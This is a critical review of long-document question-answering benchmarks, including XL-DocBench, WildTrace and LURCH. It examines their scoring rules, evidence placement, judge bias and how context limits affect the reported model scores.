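### A scoring rule for each type of answer

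Each question has a rule that depends on whether the answer is a number, a piece of text or "None". One question about US financial statistics asks for the country's total debt as a percentage of its net wealth in 2018. A system has to take the debt from table D.3 and divide it by the wealth from table B.1. The reference answer is 55.62.

The released data label this rule "percentage_exact", but the simplified scoring code in the paper accepts any percentage within 5% of the reference, so 53 and 58 would both pass. If debt grew by less than 5% that year, a model that used the 2017 debt by mistake would also pass. Text scoring is stricter, because an answer must contain the reference answer or nearly match its spelling. For an unanswerable question, the code checks only for a phrase that declines to answer.

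### Results on XL-DocBench

Wei and colleagues gave some models the full text of each document, extracted by optical character recognition (OCR), and gave others images of the pages. They also tested three agents, SimpleDoc, MDocAgent and DeepRead, which search for relevant pages and read those. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is calculated using a count of 214 questions labeled "unanswerable", inferred from the published percentages.

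| System | Input | All questions | Unanswerable | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | Search | 44.0 | 60.7 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Full text | 39.8 | 66.8 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full text | 37.3 | 70.6 | 32 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Full text | 35.8 | 39.7 | 35 |
| MDocAgent with GPT-5.4 | Search | 35.0 | 22.0 | 37 |
| DeepRead with GPT-5.4 | Search | 32.2 | 27.6 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | Full text | 30.9 | 83.6 | 22 |
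| GPT-5.2 | Page images | 22.9 | 88.3 | 12 |

When GPT-5.2 worked from page images, more than half of its correct answers were correct refusals. As on Qasper, some of these refusals may reflect a failure to find evidence.

The unanswerable questions also affect the comparison between agents and full reading. On the other 1,305 questions, all three agents did at least slightly better than GPT-5.4 did with the full text. MDocAgent and DeepRead scored below it overall because they answered questions they should have declined, though Wei and colleagues conclude from those overall scores that searching doesn't automatically help.

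A later release makes even SimpleDoc's lead doubtful. The researchers removed 174 questions because of restrictions on their source documents and scored the remaining 1,345 with a revised evaluator. GPT-5.4 with the full text now scores 38.4%, ahead of SimpleDoc's 36.2%. The removals alone can't explain SimpleDoc's new score, because it would still have scored 36.7% on the remaining questions even if it had originally answered all 174 correctly. Either the evaluator now rejects answers it used to accept, or SimpleDoc's answers changed.

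All the models that read documents directly did worse on longer ones. Short context windows explain part of this, because the researchers capped the text at 80% of each model's window. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 29.6%, had a limit of about 102,000 tokens, less than half of an average document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had limits of about 800,000 tokens, enough for all but the longest documents, and they still did worse as length increased.

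Wei and colleagues list evidence spread over several pages among the things that systems still struggle with, but the scores don't show whether systems have trouble finding the pages or combining the information on them.

**Reasoning type.** The researchers sorted the questions into 12 types. Counterfactual questions ask for a result under a changed assumption, such as a budget that is 10% higher. Coverage questions ask which items in one part of the document also appear in another, and set-difference questions ask which ones don't. The table shows six types, with question counts worked out from the percentages:

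| Type | Questions | SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, full text | Claude Opus 4.6, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 58 | 55.2 | 31.0 | 37.9 |
| Aggregation | 47 | 51.1 | 27.7 | 46.8 |
| Comparison | 235 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Set difference | 118 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 31.4 |
| Ranking | 176 | 35.8 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| Coverage | 182 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 29.1 |

Wei and colleagues infer that models can calculate well enough once they have the right evidence, but lose track of which items belong to a set. That is plausible, since a system has to see both lists in full to know what is missing from one. The scoring may also contribute, because counterfactual and aggregation questions tend to ask for a number, which can be up to 5% off and still count as correct, while set-difference questions tend to ask for a name or phrase.

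No XL-DocBench scores have turned up for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Finding the page and using it

Wei and colleagues tracked how many of the marked pages each agent had reached as its search went on, which separates failed searches from later errors. This doesn't work for models that read whole documents, because they return only an answer. Wei and colleagues also didn't test any model on the marked pages alone, so we don't know how much of Claude Opus 4.6's 60% failure rate comes from missed pages.

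An earlier benchmark, *MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024), did include that test. Ten expert annotators wrote or revised 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs, which average 47.5 pages, and recorded the evidence pages for each question. Of these questions, 494 have one evidence page, 365 have several and 223 have no answer. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 54.5% on questions with one evidence page and 41.5% on those with several.

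When given only the pages containing the evidence, GPT-4o scored about ten points higher on answerable questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose by more than 20 points, but only to about 40%. Both models still got many questions wrong. Ma and colleagues read 72 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that most came from invented content or misread visuals, though incomplete evidence also contributed. People scored only 66%, so the questions are hard even for a careful reader, or some of the reference answers are wrong.

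*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) used the same page labels for a more direct experiment. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, correctly answered 39.2% of the questions that needed several pages when it was given all the gold pages. Removing one gold page lowered its accuracy to between 15.9% and 18.5%, depending on the page. Most of the gold pages evidently matter, but the model could still answer some questions without one of them.

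In another experiment, adding up to 18 other pages to the gold pages lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2%, although no evidence was missing. Even with only the gold pages, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.4% on questions with one piece of evidence and 49.9% on those that required combining several. Much of the difficulty of multi-page questions therefore remains even when the model is given the right pages.

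For current models, the best evidence comes from Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*. They had people write 15,000 questions about charts, tables and mixed page layouts in PDFs, and tested models on 1,452 of them. In this table, a partly correct answer counts as half:

| Model | Gold pages | All pages | Three retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 74.9 |
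| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 56.0 | 59.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18 points below perfect when given the gold evidence pages, and lost less than three more points when it had to find them in the full document. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, lost 18 points when it had to find the pages itself. The strongest models now seem to have more trouble using the evidence pages than finding them.

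XL-DocBench would probably show a bigger loss from having to search for evidence than VELD-QA does, because only about 10% of VELD-QA questions have evidence on several pages, and a third concern charts in single-page documents, where there is nothing to search for. The models also read longer PDFs in batches of pages and then combined their findings, so they weren't tested on reading a long document all at once.

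### What a page label leaves out

An evidence label that names only a page doesn't show whether a model read the right row of a table, which can hold hundreds of numbers. To test whether models were misreading tables, Sourati and colleagues gave them the gold pages (those labeled as containing the evidence) again, this time with accurate transcriptions of the tables. Accuracy on table questions rose by 13 to 14 points. In an ordinary full-document test, these errors in reading tables would look the same as failures to find the page.

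Charts are worse, because text extraction can omit them. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 19.1% of chart questions correctly from the extracted text of the gold pages, and 45.5% when it also had the page images. XL-DocBench's full-text results have the same weakness, because the input can include the text of a chart's page but not the chart's information.

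GPT-5.4 scored lower on XL-DocBench's chart questions when given page images of whole documents (28.4%) than when given text (34.8%). Some of those questions may depend more on the surrounding text than on the chart, or the model may have processed hundreds of images poorly.

Page numbers can also cause scoring errors. The XL-DocBench experts sometimes recorded the number printed on a page, which may differ from the page's position in the PDF. The release includes both kinds of reference, and anyone who compares a model's citations with the wrong kind will count correct pages as missed.

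### Lookups that depend on each other

A list of evidence pages doesn't show the order in which a reader needs them. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes professional questions where one lookup determines the next. A footnote may qualify a table row three pages earlier, or a serial number may determine which wiring diagram applies. A model that finds the table but not the footnote gets a plausible number with no sign that anything is missing.

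The researchers work at Surge AI, which produces training data. They used expert-written questions about real PDFs with a median length of 27 pages. About 71% of the questions need at least two steps, and 12% need ten or more. Each question has a checklist of about 11 things a good answer must get right.

They trained Kimi-K2.7, an open-weight model, on 1,465 of these tasks. The model first learned from written feedback on earlier attempts, then practised on other tasks, earning a reward for each checklist item it satisfied. On 100 new tasks, the share of answers that satisfied the whole checklist rose from 11.0% to 24.5%, and the average share of checklist items satisfied rose from 66% to 76%. On the 19 inputs longer than 128,000 tokens, the number of complete answers rose from two to an average of about six. GPT-5.6 Sol led the public leaderboard in July 2026 with 30.7%, but the benchmark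 includes only tasks that at least two leading models had failed.

One task gives a fryer's serial number and asks for the replacement part that a certain wire connects to the control board. Before training, the model looked at the wrong wiring diagram and guessed from the parts list. Afterwards, it used the serial number to choose the diagram, traced the wire to a transformer and then looked up the part. In another task, the model before training applied a savings formula to all of a company's weekly cases, although the document limited the formula to cases that a machine had processed. Mehta and colleagues chose five such pairs of answers to illustrate the change, so these examples don't show how often training fixed this kind of error.

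The gains also don't show that the model got better at finding pages. Each prompt included the full text, up to 16 page images and a guide to the pages that were probably relevant, so much of the search was already done. A separate test gives a more direct sign. Working as an agent on office tasks, the trained model opened 90% of the source files named in the task before it started writing, up from 76%.

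## WildTrace: evidence that a document disperses naturally

For *WILDTRACE* (2026), researchers looked for distant passages that a text itself connects, and wrote a question only after finding such a connection. For XL-DocBench, by contrast, models wrote the questions first and experts then marked the evidence, which was sometimes on a single page.

WildTrace has 481 questions about 214 texts. Some of the texts are official reports on industrial and aviation accidents, and the rest are novels and stories, mostly in English with some in Chinese. An accident report may mention an operating condition, a design flaw and a missed safety check dozens of sections apart, and a reader has to connect all three to understand the accident. WildTrace uses evidence already in the text because a planted fact can differ in style from the text around it, which may help a model find it.

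### Links first, questions afterwards

The researchers split each text into overlapping windows of about 25,000 characters, or roughly 4,500 words. A language model listed the people, events, quotations, dates and relations in each window, and every entry had to include a quotation or an exact position in the text. Fixed rules and a language model then proposed links between the entries, such as one event causing another. The researchers kept only the links that the surrounding text supported.

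The linked facts form a network that a program can search for patterns. For example, two separate conditions that led to the same explosion can become a question about why it happened. Once they had a pattern, the researchers wrote the question, a reference answer and a rubric listing the facts and relations that earn points.

They searched for seven kinds of relation, and each has between 65 and 73 questions in the final set:

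- Forward chain: one fact leads to the next, as when a fault in a refinery tank leads to an explosion, and the explosion to a new law.
- Intersection: several scattered descriptions fit only one person or thing, such as a pale boy of fifteen who plays the violin and has a printing press.
- Comparison: two passages differ on the same point, such as how a plant responded to two acid leaks a year apart.
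- Temporal reconstruction: the text tells events out of order, and the model has to work out when each happened.
- Causal attribution: several separate factors together explain one outcome, such as the worn threads on a part that failed in an aircraft.
- Abductive inference: a detail elsewhere in the text best explains something puzzling, such as why rescuers had to ask a plant operator to draw maps of a building.
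- Counterfactual: the model has to say what would have turned out differently if one event had not happened.

These categories overlap, since a counterfactual question usually involves causes too. But when two annotators relabelled 98 questions without seeing the original labels, each agreed with those labels about 90% of the time.

### Two characters wrongly blamed

One comparison question concerns two characters who look guilty because a message is missing. In the first episode, Jack Tanerton sails on the *Rose of Delhi*. The Rector has written a letter forbidding him to go, but Aunt Dean burns it, along with Jack's own farewell letter. Everyone therefore thinks Jack has defied an order he never received, and he nearly loses his inheritance.

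In the second episode, Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof that she is married. James West later returns with a marriage certificate from Bristol. He had written to her in Ireland, but his letters went astray, and he was then wounded in battle, so his silence didn't mean he had abandoned her.

The question names both characters and asks the model to compare the episodes. A full answer must explain that someone deliberately hid the truth about Jack, whereas Mamie lacked a document and her husband's letters did not reach her.

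Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7 out of 100. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 36.7 because it treated both cases as the same general misunderstanding. GPT-5.1 scored 45.7 because it found part of Jack's story but missed most of Mamie's.

The researchers marked five passages as evidence in this text, which they estimate at 950,000 tokens. Jack's two passages are 9.2% and 9.3% of the way through, and Mamie's three are between 80.2% and 81.6%. The evidence is in two places, about 670,000 tokens apart by the same estimate. Finding both places is easier than that distance suggests because the question includes the names of the people and the ship, so a simple word search would lead to either episode.

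It is also debatable how natural this connection is. The text appears to be several volumes of Ellen Wood's Victorian Johnny Ludlow tales joined in one file, and the two episodes come from different tales. Wood wrote all the evidence, but the question connected the two episodes. An accident report is different because its sections were written to explain a single event.

### Checking that every clue is needed

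A pattern in the network didn't guarantee a good question, so the researchers ran 3,506 candidates through a series of checks. They call each passage of evidence a clue.

To filter out questions that models could answer from memory, WildTrace rejected any question on which a strong model earned at least 35% of the rubric points without the document. This removed 1,343 candidates, or 38%. The exact cut-off made little difference, since setting it at 30% would have removed 41% of candidates and setting it at 40% would have removed 36%.

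Next, the researchers removed one clue at a time and rejected the question if the remaining clues still determined the answer. They also tested each clue alone, with 2,000 characters of text on either side, and rejected the question if that passage was enough to earn 60% or more of the essential points. In a final review, they rejected any question that one clue could answer completely.

WildTrace then gave strong models all the clue passages without the rest of the document. If no model earned at least half of the points, WildTrace treated the question or its rubric as faulty. Other checks tested whether the text supported each rubric point and, by default, whether the clues spanned at least a tenth of the document. Human reviewers inspected the remaining questions and repaired or rejected those with problems. Of the 3,506 candidates, 481 (13.7%) passed.

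None of these checks removed questions for being answerable by models from the full text, so such filtering didn't lower WildTrace's scores, whereas it did lower scores on XL-DocBench and LongBench v2.

The clue checks also make full marks more meaningful than on most of the earlier benchmarks, because a model that earns every point has probably found all the clues, or the same facts elsewhere in the text. A partial score is much harder to interpret. For example, one question is about the 2008 explosion at a Bayer plant, which the report's executive summary attributes to a departure from the written start-up procedures. A model gets 50 points for naming the step the workers skipped, which is in a later section, and 50 for saying that the plant was restarting after a long shutdown, which is in the summary. The question points to the executive summary, so a model can get half marks just by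 looking there.

The memory check matters most for the novels. The researchers describe the literature as lesser-known, but the questions cover Jane Austen's *Northanger Abbey*, *The Phantom of the Opera*, *The House of the Seven Gables* and a Sherlock Holmes collection, and models have certainly seen a lot of writing about these books. The check tests each question separately, so questions about obscure details of a famous book can remain in the benchmark. It also allows a model to earn up to a third of the points from memory, and newer models may remember more than those the researchers used. The public release includes the rubrics and reference answers, which makes future contamination more likely.

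### The July 2026 results

The researchers gave 18 systems each question with the full document and told them to use only the document and include every specific detail. Three models graded the answers against the rubric. The table shows the average percentage of points earned by eight of the systems, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers only documents of up to 500,000 tokens.

| Model | All texts | 95% interval | Texts up to 500,000 tokens |
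|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 72.7–77.7 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.6 | 69.7–75.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 68.3–73.7 | 72.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70.9 | 68.2–73.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 70.1 | 67.4–72.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4 | 57.6–63.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.1 | 38.8–45.2 | 50.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.1 | 31.4–38.6 | 52.3 |

The intervals of the top five overlap, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is uncertain. None of these models is current, and no WildTrace scores were found for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

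Like mean evidence F1, these averages don't show how many questions a model answered completely. The score is closer to recall than to F1 because the rubric gives points for required facts and takes none away for irrelevant ones. Combined with the instruction to include every detail, this favours long answers.

### What the scores with the clues supplied show

When strong models received only the clue passages, they scored 97% on average, with a median of 100%. The best system scored 75.3% with the full documents, about 22 points lower. These figures suggest that combining the clues is fairly easy once a model has them, and that much of the difficulty lies in picking the right passages out of a long text. WildTrace also mentions this difficulty, but it describes the main problem as a gap between having access to information and reasoning over it.

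The 97% probably overstates how well any one model reasons. The check required only one strong model to succeed, so the figure seems to be based on the best score on each question rather than one model's average. The check also removed questions, but only a few, and 3% of the final questions had a best score below 60%.

A more important reason is how WildTrace wrote its rubrics. It had several models answer with the evidence supplied, kept the facts or structure on which the answers agreed, and cut the rest as padding. A rubric that covers mainly what models say when they have the evidence will naturally give high scores to models that have it.

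Seeing only the clue passages also helps a model choose which details to mention. If a question asks how a character's life would have differed without a kidnapping, a model that has read the whole novel may list ten consequences and omit the two in the rubric. A model given only the clue passages has few other consequences to choose from. So part of the 22-point gap may come from questions that don't make clear what a complete answer should include, rather than from missed evidence.

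The researchers describe several common errors in the full-document answers. In one, a model builds its answer around a single striking passage and leaves out the distant clue that completes it, which is a failure to find or select evidence. In another, a model retells events in the order they appear in the text instead of the order they happened, which is a failure of reasoning. The researchers don't say how often each error occurred.

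### A drop after the shortest texts

The researchers report that scores decline gradually as texts get longer, with some increases along the way. The published averages for the six best systems show a more specific pattern when the seven kinds of question are combined:

| Length of text (tokens) | Questions | Average score of the six best systems |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 90 | 84.7 |
| 128,000–181,000 | 59 | 70.0 |
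| 181,000–256,000 | 61 | 70.0 |
| 256,000–362,000 | 58 | 67.0 |
| 362,000–512,000 | 59 | 71.2 |
| 512,000–724,000 | 58 | 61.5 |
| 724,000–1 million | 93 | 70.8 |

Scores fall by about 15 points after the shortest group and then show no steady decline. The best systems did as well on texts of nearly a million tokens as on texts of 150,000. The 61.5% score is lower than the rest, but it is based on only 58 questions, so some of the difference could be chance.

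If length alone caused the first drop, scores should keep falling as the texts get several times longer. Differences between the questions may explain part of the drop. Many questions about the shortest texts ask for two or three facts, while some about longer texts ask for eight to ten numbered steps. Unlike NovelHopQA and Fiction.liveBench, WildTrace doesn't use the same question at different text lengths, so its results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the questions.

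WildTrace's document lengths are also too high by the usual measure. *Northanger Abbey* has about 77,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens, but WildTrace counts it as about 145,000 tokens. By the same ratio, the 950,000-token text in the Jack and Mamie example would be closer to 700,000 tokens.

### From intersections to counterfactuals

Across all 18 systems, the average score was 70% on intersection questions, 61% on comparisons and 49% on counterfactuals. The other four kinds averaged 53% to 54%. The six best systems scored higher on everything, but the gap between intersections and counterfactuals was just as wide. For those six, the published averages also show how each kind of question changed with length:

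| Relation | Texts up to 128,000 tokens | Texts of 128,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87.5 | 84.1 |
| Comparison | 91.1 | 73.7 |
| Forward chain | 82.7 | 68.0 |
| Temporal reconstruction | 82.2 | 65.4 |
| Abductive inference | 88.6 | 64.6 |
| Causal attribution | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| Counterfactual | 82.4 | 59.2 |

WildTrace suggests that counterfactual questions are hardest because a model has to keep track of what happened and what would have happened without mixing the two. But in the shortest texts, the best systems did about as well on counterfactuals as on forward chains and slightly better than on causal questions. If this were the main problem, counterfactuals should be harder in short texts too.

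The wording of the questions may also explain why scores barely fell in longer texts. An intersection question has to describe what the model is looking for, and some quote the text directly. One asks for a character who "adroitly slipped her feet out of the snowy shoes she had brought in". A model can find that passage by matching words, as in a plain needle test, and this should not get much harder in a longer text.

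Counterfactual questions often state only that an event didn't happen and leave the model to find the consequences. The question about the kidnapping asks which facts, numbers or outcomes would have been different without it. In a long novel, that could include nearly every later event. The longer the text, the more passages the model has to search and the more consequences it could choose that the rubric doesn't list, which fits the fall from 82% to 59%.

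The kind of relation accounts for only a small part of the differences between individual scores. In WildTrace's statistical breakdown, it explained about 3% of the variation beyond what the other factors explained, compared with about 19% for the choice of model. Whether the text was a report or a novel explained almost nothing, which is somewhat surprising because reports have headings and standard terms that should make evidence easier to find. All the factors together explained 35% of the variation, and the rest probably comes from the individual questions.

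### Zeros for texts that were too long

If a text exceeded the limit the researchers set for a model, they didn't send it, and the model scored zero. MiniMax-M2.7 got no points on the Jack and Mamie question for this reason. Its overall score was the lowest of the 18 models, and the gap between its score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is partly due to their different context windows.

Kimi-K2.6 shows how large the effect can be. It scored 52.3% on the 323 questions about texts of up to 500,000 tokens. If it scored zero on the other 158, its overall average would be

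52.3 × 323 / 481 = 35.1,

which is exactly its published score. Even the 52.3% probably includes zeros. Kimi-K2.6's limit for English texts was a million characters, or about 330,000 tokens by WildTrace's count, so it couldn't have received the longer texts in that group either. On texts that fit, it must have scored above 60%, which would put it much closer to the leading systems than the overall ranking suggests.

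A zero of this kind is a fair result for someone who needs a model to read a million tokens at once, but it doesn't measure the model's ability to find or combine evidence.

GPT-5.1's result on the Jack and Mamie question may involve a similar problem. Its listed limit was 1.05 million characters, roughly 350,000 tokens by the same count, so it shouldn't have received this text, yet it scored 45.7. If it received only the start of the text, up to its limit, it would have seen Jack's passages at 9% but not Mamie's at 80%. That would explain why its answer included part of Jack's story but missed most of Mamie's. WildTrace presents this as a failure to include one side of the comparison, but the model may never have received Mamie's passages.

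Short windows don't affect the leading systems' scores in this way, since all had the same high limit. But the ranking may depend on how the researchers treated failed runs. On the shorter texts, GPT-5.5 has scores for only 295 of the 323 questions. In a separate analysis of uncertainty, its overall score is 64.2% instead of 71.0%, and it drops from third place to eighth. The difference would make sense if that analysis counted missing answers as zero and the main table left them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first in both, with 74.4% in the uncertainty analysis.

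### Judges that see the rubric but not the source

The three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were given the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the document. None of them was among the 18 systems tested, but eight of the 18 were Claude, Qwen or Gemini models. A judge might give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own model family. The researchers' link to the Qwen team is another reason to check for this bias, since four of the systems were Qwen models.

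*WILDTRACE* tests whether its Qwen judge favors Qwen models. On average, the judge scored Qwen models 4.06 points lower than the other two judges did, and other models 3.88 points lower, so it was stricter overall but did not favor its own family. Leaving it out changed no model's average by more than 1.8 points.

To test whether judges missed errors because they couldn't see the source, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 124 answers twice, first with only the rubric and then with the correct facts and clue passages as well. The average score rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, so judges given only the rubric don't seem to be too generous overall. But 6% of the answers lost at least 20 points because they had seemed right under the rubric but contradicted the text or invented details.

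Two human experts also scored 60 answers. Their scores correlated at about 0.85 with the judges' average, and neither side was consistently more generous. On a typical answer, the two scores differed by about 14 points out of 100. Averages over hundreds of questions can be reliable despite errors of that size, but a single score like GPT-5.1's 45.7 is much less reliable. The experts started from scores a model had drafted, which may have pulled their judgements closer to the judges'.

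The family test covers only Qwen. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the highest average score of the three judges, 67.4%, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60.9% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Raising every model's score equally wouldn't change the ranking, but favoring Gemini models would help Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leads Claude Opus 4.8 by only 2.7 points. The public release includes each judge's scores, so other researchers can check for such favoritism without running the models again.

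## LURCH: measuring how far apart the evidence lies

Qin and colleagues built LURCH, published in October 2026, to separate the effect of length from other differences between questions, which WildTrace couldn't do. They took questions from existing benchmarks, measured how much evidence each question has and how widely it is spread, and estimated how much each property lowers a model's score.

LURCH contains 6,550 questions selected from an initial 323,040, all in English and about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text were removed. The questions come from 12 benchmarks, including SciTrek, Loong, CorpusQA, LongBench v2 and ∞Bench, though the paper counts 17 sources because it lists parts of some benchmarks separately. Three sources supply 71% of the questions: DocFinQA (1,994 questions about financial documents), HotpotQA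 (1,663 about Wikipedia articles) and SciTrek (1,000).

If a benchmark came with marked evidence, Qin and colleagues used that evidence. Otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out passages that might help, and the researchers expanded each one to its full paragraph or table. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then tried to answer the question from those passages alone. The researchers kept the question only if Flash succeeded in all three attempts.

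### Scope, dispersion and reasoning depth

Let L be the length of the document in tokens and S the number of tokens of evidence. Let a be the position of the first evidence token and b the position of the last. Then

Scope = S / L

Dispersion = [(b − a + 1) − S] / (L − S).

The numerator of the second fraction is the amount of non-evidence text between the first and last pieces of evidence, and the denominator is all the non-evidence text in the document. Dispersion is therefore 0 if the evidence is one continuous span, and 1 if the evidence begins with the document's first token and ends with its last.

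A document of 100,000 tokens might have evidence at tokens 10,000–10,199, 50,000–50,299 and 90,000–90,499. The three passages have 200, 300 and 500 tokens, so S is 1,000 and scope is 1%. The span from the start of the first passage to the end of the last is 80,500 tokens, of which 79,500 are not evidence. Dispersion is 79,500/99,000, or 0.80.

If the same 1,000 tokens of evidence instead lie between tokens 10,000 and 12,999, with some at each end of that stretch, scope is still 1%. But only 2,000 tokens of other text lie in between, so dispersion is 2,000/99,000, or 0.02.

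The formula does not account for how the evidence is distributed between the first and last passages. If a document begins with 900 tokens of evidence and ends with a single passage of 100 tokens, dispersion is 99,000/99,000, or 1. Ten passages of 100 tokens, evenly spaced from the first token to the last, also give 1, although a reader has to find ten places instead of two. WildTrace's question about Jack and Mamie has a dispersion of about 0.72, with evidence in only two parts of the text.

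In LURCH, 11% of the questions have a dispersion of 0, and the median for the rest is 0.39. The evidence is usually a tiny part of the document, with a median scope of 0.66%.

Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A step that reads a fact straight from the evidence has depth 1. For any other step,

depth = 1 + the greatest depth among the steps it uses.

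A question's depth is the depth of the deepest step that feeds directly into its answer. Qin and colleagues give the example of asking which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. Finding each release year has depth 1, and comparing the years has depth 2. With ten films the depth would still be 2, because a reader can look up the years in any order. Asking where the earlier film's director was born would raise the depth to 4, because the reader has to identify the earlier film, then find its director, then find the director's birthplace.

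A language model drew up these chains, and they are rough. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra assigned the same depth to only 65.6% of the questions. Two people then compared the models' chains for 40 questions, including 20 where the depths differed. For those 20, one person preferred Gemini's chain in 14 cases, while the other preferred it in two and accepted both chains in the remaining 18. The researchers used Gemini's chains.

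### What the regression compares

GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B each answered every question three times with the full document. Qin and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a score from length, scope, dispersion and depth.

The regression also gives every source and every model its own baseline, so in effect it compares SciTrek questions with other SciTrek questions. SciTrek has widely spread evidence and requires a lot of counting, while HotpotQA has evidence close together and requires little. In a direct comparison of the two, the difficulty of counting would look like an effect of dispersion.

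The researchers express each effect as the predicted change in score when one property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its source and the others stay the same:

| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

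Dispersion has the smallest effect of the four, lowering accuracy by 1.10 points, or about one more wrong answer in 90 questions. Going by the published group results, the models scored about 85% on average, so this raises the failure rate by roughly 7%.

The figure for depth understates how much depth matters. In eight of the 17 sources, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the same depth, so those sources count as zero change. In the other nine, depth lowers scores by 3.02 points, more than scope (2.72), length (2.12) or dispersion (0.77).

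Qin and colleagues also found that extra length does slightly more harm when the evidence is spread out. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowers scores by 2.01 points when dispersion is high and by 1.13 when it is low. The difference of 0.88 points (interval 0.32 to 1.45) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The abstract describes this as performance that "degrades sharply" with dispersed evidence and "remains relatively stable" with localised evidence, which suggests a much larger contrast than 2.01 against 1.13. The description fits Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly better, since its predicted score rises by 0.64 points with length when dispersion is low and falls by 0.85 when it is high, but even that is hardly a sharp drop. The percentiles cover only the middle half of the lengths in each source, so scores could well fall more from 32,000 tokens to 256,000.

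Length hurts performance even when dispersion is low, which fits the findings of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the paper by Du and colleagues mentioned earlier. Du and colleagues found that scores tended to fall even when they padded inputs with blank space and placed the evidence right before the question, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 kept perfect scores on one task.

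### Combinations, and the part SciTrek plays

The gaps are wider when scope and dispersion change together. Qin and colleagues split the questions from each source into thirds on each property and compared the scores with the average for the same source and model. The table gives the difference in percentage points:

| | Low dispersion | Middle | High dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scope | +3.6 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
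| Middle | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| High scope | −2.0 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

The easiest and hardest corners differ by 6.5 points, and the gap stays above six whichever source the researchers leave out. Dispersion seems to matter most when there is little evidence to find. In the top row, scores fall by 3.8 points as dispersion increases, but in the bottom row they rise and then fall, and the two ends differ by less than a point. These are raw averages that don't adjust for length or depth.

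The two properties also tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.45 within sources, which makes their effects harder to separate. The correlation is partly built in, because a reader who marks more passages is more likely to mark one near each end.

Another finding in the abstract is that questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than questions with an extreme value on one. The data favor this but don't establish it, because the intervals for the two groups overlap a lot. Scores were 5.4 points below average on the 164 questions of the first kind, with an interval from 9.6 to 1.3 below. They were 2.8 points below average on the 345 questions with one extreme value and the other two properties no higher than the median, with an interval from 5.4 to 0.2 below.

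The most striking drop is on questions with both high dispersion and high depth, where scores are 8.0 points below average, but 62% of those questions come from SciTrek. Among high-dispersion questions, scores on the deepest third were 6.7 points lower than on the shallowest third. That gap shrinks to 0.8 points without SciTrek and grows to 12.6 within SciTrek alone. The result may therefore reflect the difficulty of counting authors and references across papers more than the effect of dispersed evidence in general. Qin and colleagues call it a candidate for further study.

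None of these properties helps much in predicting the score on an individual question. The researchers tested the regression on questions that weren't used to fit it. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a version that already included the source, model and length reduced the prediction error by 0.58%. Adding length to a version that included the source and model reduced it by even less. Most of the difference in difficulty between questions must come from something else, perhaps the wording or how much similar text surrounds the evidence.

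### Why the true effect could be larger or smaller

LURCH is observational and did not move any evidence, so questions with spread-out evidence may be harder for some other reason that the regression leaves out. The baselines remove differences between sources but not between questions from the same source. For example, a DocFinQA question with figures from two distant tables may also need a less familiar ratio.

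The evidence labels add noise to the dispersion scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to include any segment that might be useful, even one only "tangentially related". For XL-DocBench, models proposed about four times as many evidence pages as experts later marked, and LURCH's labels may also include too much. Because dispersion depends only on the first and last passages, one needless passage near the end of a document can raise it from 0.02 to almost 1. The check by Gemini 3.7 Flash can't catch this because it only tests whether the passages are enough to answer the question. WildTrace tested whether each clue was necessary by removing one at a time.

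Random errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller, but they could also create a false one. If a document has many passages that look relevant but aren't, the labels will tend to be spread out, and the answering models may score lower because of those passages rather than the distance.

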